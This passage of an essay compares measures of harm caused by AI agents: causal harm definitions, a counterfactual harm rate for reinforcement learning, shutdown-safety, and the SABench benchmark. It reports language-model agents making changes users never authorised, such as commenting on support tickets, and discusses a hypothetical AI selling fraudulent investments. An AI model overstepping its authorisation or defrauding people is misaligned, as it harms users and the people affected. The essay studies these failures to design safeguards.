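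Richens and colleagues' method can count harm to a victim who would have suffered the same loss anyway. Suppose a thief steals a man's golf clubs a moment before a second thief would have taken them. The total harm is zero, because the man would have lost his clubs either way. But the analyst can also calculate the *direct* harm by holding the second thief's behaviour fixed as it actually was, which means he takes nothing even if the first theft doesn't happen. The man would then have kept his clubs, so the direct harm is their full value.

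Richens and colleagues argue that no single rule could replace the modeller's choice of which causal paths to count. In one case, a thief takes $1 from a man before a more skilled thief can take $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that the thief did harm and the shooter didn't. To match these judgments, they use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets the modeller tailor the result, and want a principled way to choose the paths.

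Beckers and colleagues' rule also faces serious objections. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried to save him. But the causal test can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore counts the officer's decision as a harm. Requiring strict harm doesn't exclude the case, because attempting a rescue would have been just as bad. An agent with a penalty based on this definition could lose reward for failing to stop a disaster it had no way to stop.

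Comparing people to a default level can also miss a harm. If someone robs a man of $100 and a friend gives him $100, he is back at his default, so the robbery doesn't count as a harm. Likewise, a Ponzi scheme would count as harmless if a government later repaid the savers in full.

Beckers and colleagues' definition handles the red-light case better than Richens and colleagues' measure. Doing nothing kills the pedestrian, so Richens and colleagues' measure gives zero harm for driving on unless somebody chooses braking as the default action. Beckers and colleagues' definition compares driving on with every alternative, so nobody has to specify braking. But deciding what caused what, in the sense this definition uses, is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the models to be small in practice, while Richens and colleagues point out that even their own simple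 model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

### Judging before the event

Both definitions measure the harm of an act in a known situation, but an agent has to decide before it knows whether the asteroid will hit. If a strike is 99% likely and the savers would lose 100 to the Ponzi scheme in the event of a miss, the expected harm is 1, the same as the ordinary impact penalty. For Alice the expected harm is zero, and the default level makes no difference, because she gives no weight to the worlds in which anybody falls below it.

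Beckers and colleagues discuss giving unlikely harms more weight by treating small probabilities as larger than they are. Experiments show that people often do this, and government policies seem to reflect it too. If an agent treated a 1% chance as 5%, the expected harm of the scheme would rise from 1 to 5. But people also sometimes treat small chances as zero, and an agent that did the same would ignore the savers. Neither kind of weighting helps with Alice if her assumption leaves the asteroid no chance of missing.

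*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a measure that has a larger effect. It is a version of the causal account that uses the AI's internal model of the world. The measure is the probability that another decision would have turned out badly, given that a baseline decision turned out harmless. With the same asteroid, not running the scheme turns out harmless only in the 1% of cases where the asteroid misses. Running the scheme would have hurt the savers in all of those cases, so the measure is 1 instead of 0.01. If the agent is certain of a strike, no harmless cases remain and the measure is undefined. Looking only at surviving worlds has the same limit.

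Designers could instead count the harm sooner. If an outcome includes whether people own sound investments, the savers fall below the default as soon as they hand over their money, and the agent doesn't need to forecast what happens when they ask for it back. But the designers then have to recognise in advance that fraud matters.

### A harm rate with a doomed reference

A learning agent that maximises the average outcome may help most people by hurting some. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise this with a harm rate. For people in state $x$, it is the probability that action $a$ gives a worse outcome than a reference action $a'$:

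$$HR(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t = x\big).$$

$Y_t(a)$ is the outcome at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$. The agent maximises the discounted sum of the outcome minus $\beta$ times the harm rate. Designers can fix one reference action or use a reference policy, such as the treatment doctors give now.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the reference. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With $\beta = 5$, the score was 5.11 and the harm rate 8.1%. These figures depend on the assumption that a patient's results under two treatments are uncorrelated once the model accounts for the patient's state. Nobody can check this from data, because no patient receives both treatments at once. With a perfect correlation,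 the harm rate was 11.3%.

The harm rate is zero whenever the reference leads to the worst possible outcome, because nothing can be worse. The penalty then has no effect and the agent maximises the average score, which is the behaviour the penalty was meant to correct. Suppose ten patients will all die without treatment, which scores 0. Drug A would bring all ten to 6. Drug B would bring eight of them to 9 and leave two in misery at 1, an average of 7.4. If the reference is no treatment, both drugs have a harm rate of zero and the agent chooses drug B. If the reference is drug A, then drug B harms two patients in ten. With $\beta = 10$, drug B scores $7.4 - 2 = 5.4$ against 6 for drug A, so the agent chooses drug A.

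If the reference leads to the worst outcome with probability $p$, the harm rate can't exceed $1-p$. So if one untreated patient in ten would survive, even a drug that kills every patient has a harm rate of at most 10%. The outcome score would still count the deaths, but the extra penalty for harming individuals would be small.

The harm rate also misses delayed harm when no disaster is coming. It compares outcomes at the same step as the action, so a drug that ruins the liver two years later has a harm rate of zero on the day the patient takes it. Two years later, it compares two new treatments for a patient whose liver has already failed. The drug still lowers the total outcome, so the agent has some reason to avoid it, but the penalty for harm never applies.

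### Switching the agent off halfway

Turner, one of the researchers who devised attainable utility, once proposed that an impact measure should be shutdown-safe, meaning that it should penalize any plan that would have a high impact if somebody switched the agent off partway through. For example, an agent that juggles bombs may cause no explosion while it keeps juggling, but switching it off would be catastrophic. Operators may need to switch an agent off, and a plan that is safe only if the agent finishes it can also go wrong at any step. Turner later stopped grading impact measures by the list of properties that included this one, but designers could still use the requirement by itself.

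The test works well for disasters that the agent's own work is preventing. A surgical robot that stops after the first incision leaves the patient to bleed, so its plan fails unless somebody can take over. The driving agent fails when it sets off towards the red light, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent stopped controlling it. Inaction rollouts already produce these results, and with either method the designers would have to make an exception for driving and surgery or require a fail-safe, such as a brake that engages when the agent stops acting.

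The requirement doesn't reveal a harm that an outside disaster hides. Switching off the AI that runs the Ponzi scheme doesn't stop the asteroid, so the savers die before they ask for their money no matter when the AI stops.

The results are more mixed for the agent that drains a reservoir and later deflects the asteroid. Shutting it down just after the draining doesn't reveal the harm from draining, because the asteroid then hits. If it is shut down just after the deflection, the drought does come, but an impact penalty still counts no loss because it compares the outcome with a ruined world. Using a default level at this second check would count the drought, because people without water are below that level and would have had water if the agent had left the reservoir alone.

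### Counting what nobody permitted

SABench, the benchmark used in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, checks whether a model made unauthorised changes, without measuring their consequences. Eleven frontier language models each attempted 201 office tasks once, involving email, calendars and support tickets. On average across the models, 15.2% of runs included unauthorised changes, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%.

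Each task comes with an initial state, a set of conditions for success and a list of the changes that the user has authorised. A program checks each run in four steps:

1. It extracts every change that the agent successfully made, and notes the tool, the action, the item and the fields affected.
2. It replays those changes on the initial state, to see whether the agent achieved the goal.
3. It removes the authorised changes from the list, along with trivial ones such as marking an email as read after answering it.
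4. If any change remains, the run counts as having caused collateral damage.

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. The complaint is in the inbox and is linked to a ticket in the ticket system. Four of the eleven models achieved the goal by answering the email, but then commented on the ticket without authorisation.

Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests. The authorised list for these tasks is empty because the agent should ask before it changes anything, but the models made a change in 38.8% of runs. In the other tasks, 8.4% of all runs and 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal included an unauthorised change.

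A coming disaster wouldn't change any of these scores, because the checker makes no forecast. Suppose a flood will destroy the office's computers tonight, and a user asks the agent to cancel one occurrence of a weekly meeting. If the agent cancels the whole series, the extra cancellations still count against it, even though the calendar will be gone by morning. The benchmark's stated measure is "authorization noncompliance, not realized harm".

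If designers turned this check into a penalty, it would handle the asteroid example better than most impact penalties do. They could authorise Alice to output an x-coordinate and nothing else. Outputting the coordinate would incur no penalty, however much it changed the world. Alice would incur the full penalty from her first sale of a fraudulent investment, whatever probability she assigned to an asteroid strike. With a penalty of 10 for each unauthorised act, she would have no reason to sell an investment that gained her 5.

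The check has the opposite fault from a forecast, because it ignores consequences even when they matter. An agent that emailed everyone in the building about the flood would get the same mark as one that left a stray comment on a ticket. A permitted act can also do great damage. The checker compares the kind of change and its target but doesn't check whether an email is truthful, so an AI with permission to sell investments could sell fraudulent ones. Armstrong's exempt output wire had the same weakness.

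### Who sets the standard

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default level. In their account, whether leaving no tip harms a waiter depends on whether waiters can normally expect one, as they can in the United States but not in much of Europe. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. Richens and colleagues likewise leave the default action to whoever uses their measure. But a designer would then have to decide what everybody affected by an AI is entitled to expect, which is much of the work that an impact penalty was supposed to avoid.

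The choice of default can also bring the original problem back. Beckers and colleagues consider a rescuer who pulls a drowning woman from a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. The rescuer harmed her if the default is a rescue without injury and such a rescue was possible, but not if the default is drowning, which is what she faced without help. Beckers and colleagues find the lower default quite defensible in her case. But a designer who lowers the default to match each victim's prospects will set it at death for anyone in the path of an asteroid, and then nothing an AI does to those people will count as harm.

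The default therefore has to stay high even when people's prospects are bad. A high default needn't penalize an agent for every misfortune. An operation may bring only temporary relief to a patient with an incurable disease. She may still be far below the default of good health, but the surgeon hasn't harmed her, because no alternative would have left her better off.

Permissions also require judgement, even in an office. Three people who had no part in designing SABench judged whether 106 possible changes were authorised. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the checker 72 times. A more permissive rule, which counts only changes visible outside the organisation, also lowers the share of runs with unauthorised changes from 15.2% to 7.6%.

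An agent can ask when it is unsure. The experimenters told three of the models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the harder tasks, this cut the share of runs with unauthorised changes by between 52% and 71%, though the models still made such changes in 5% to 12% of runs. They also achieved the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points.
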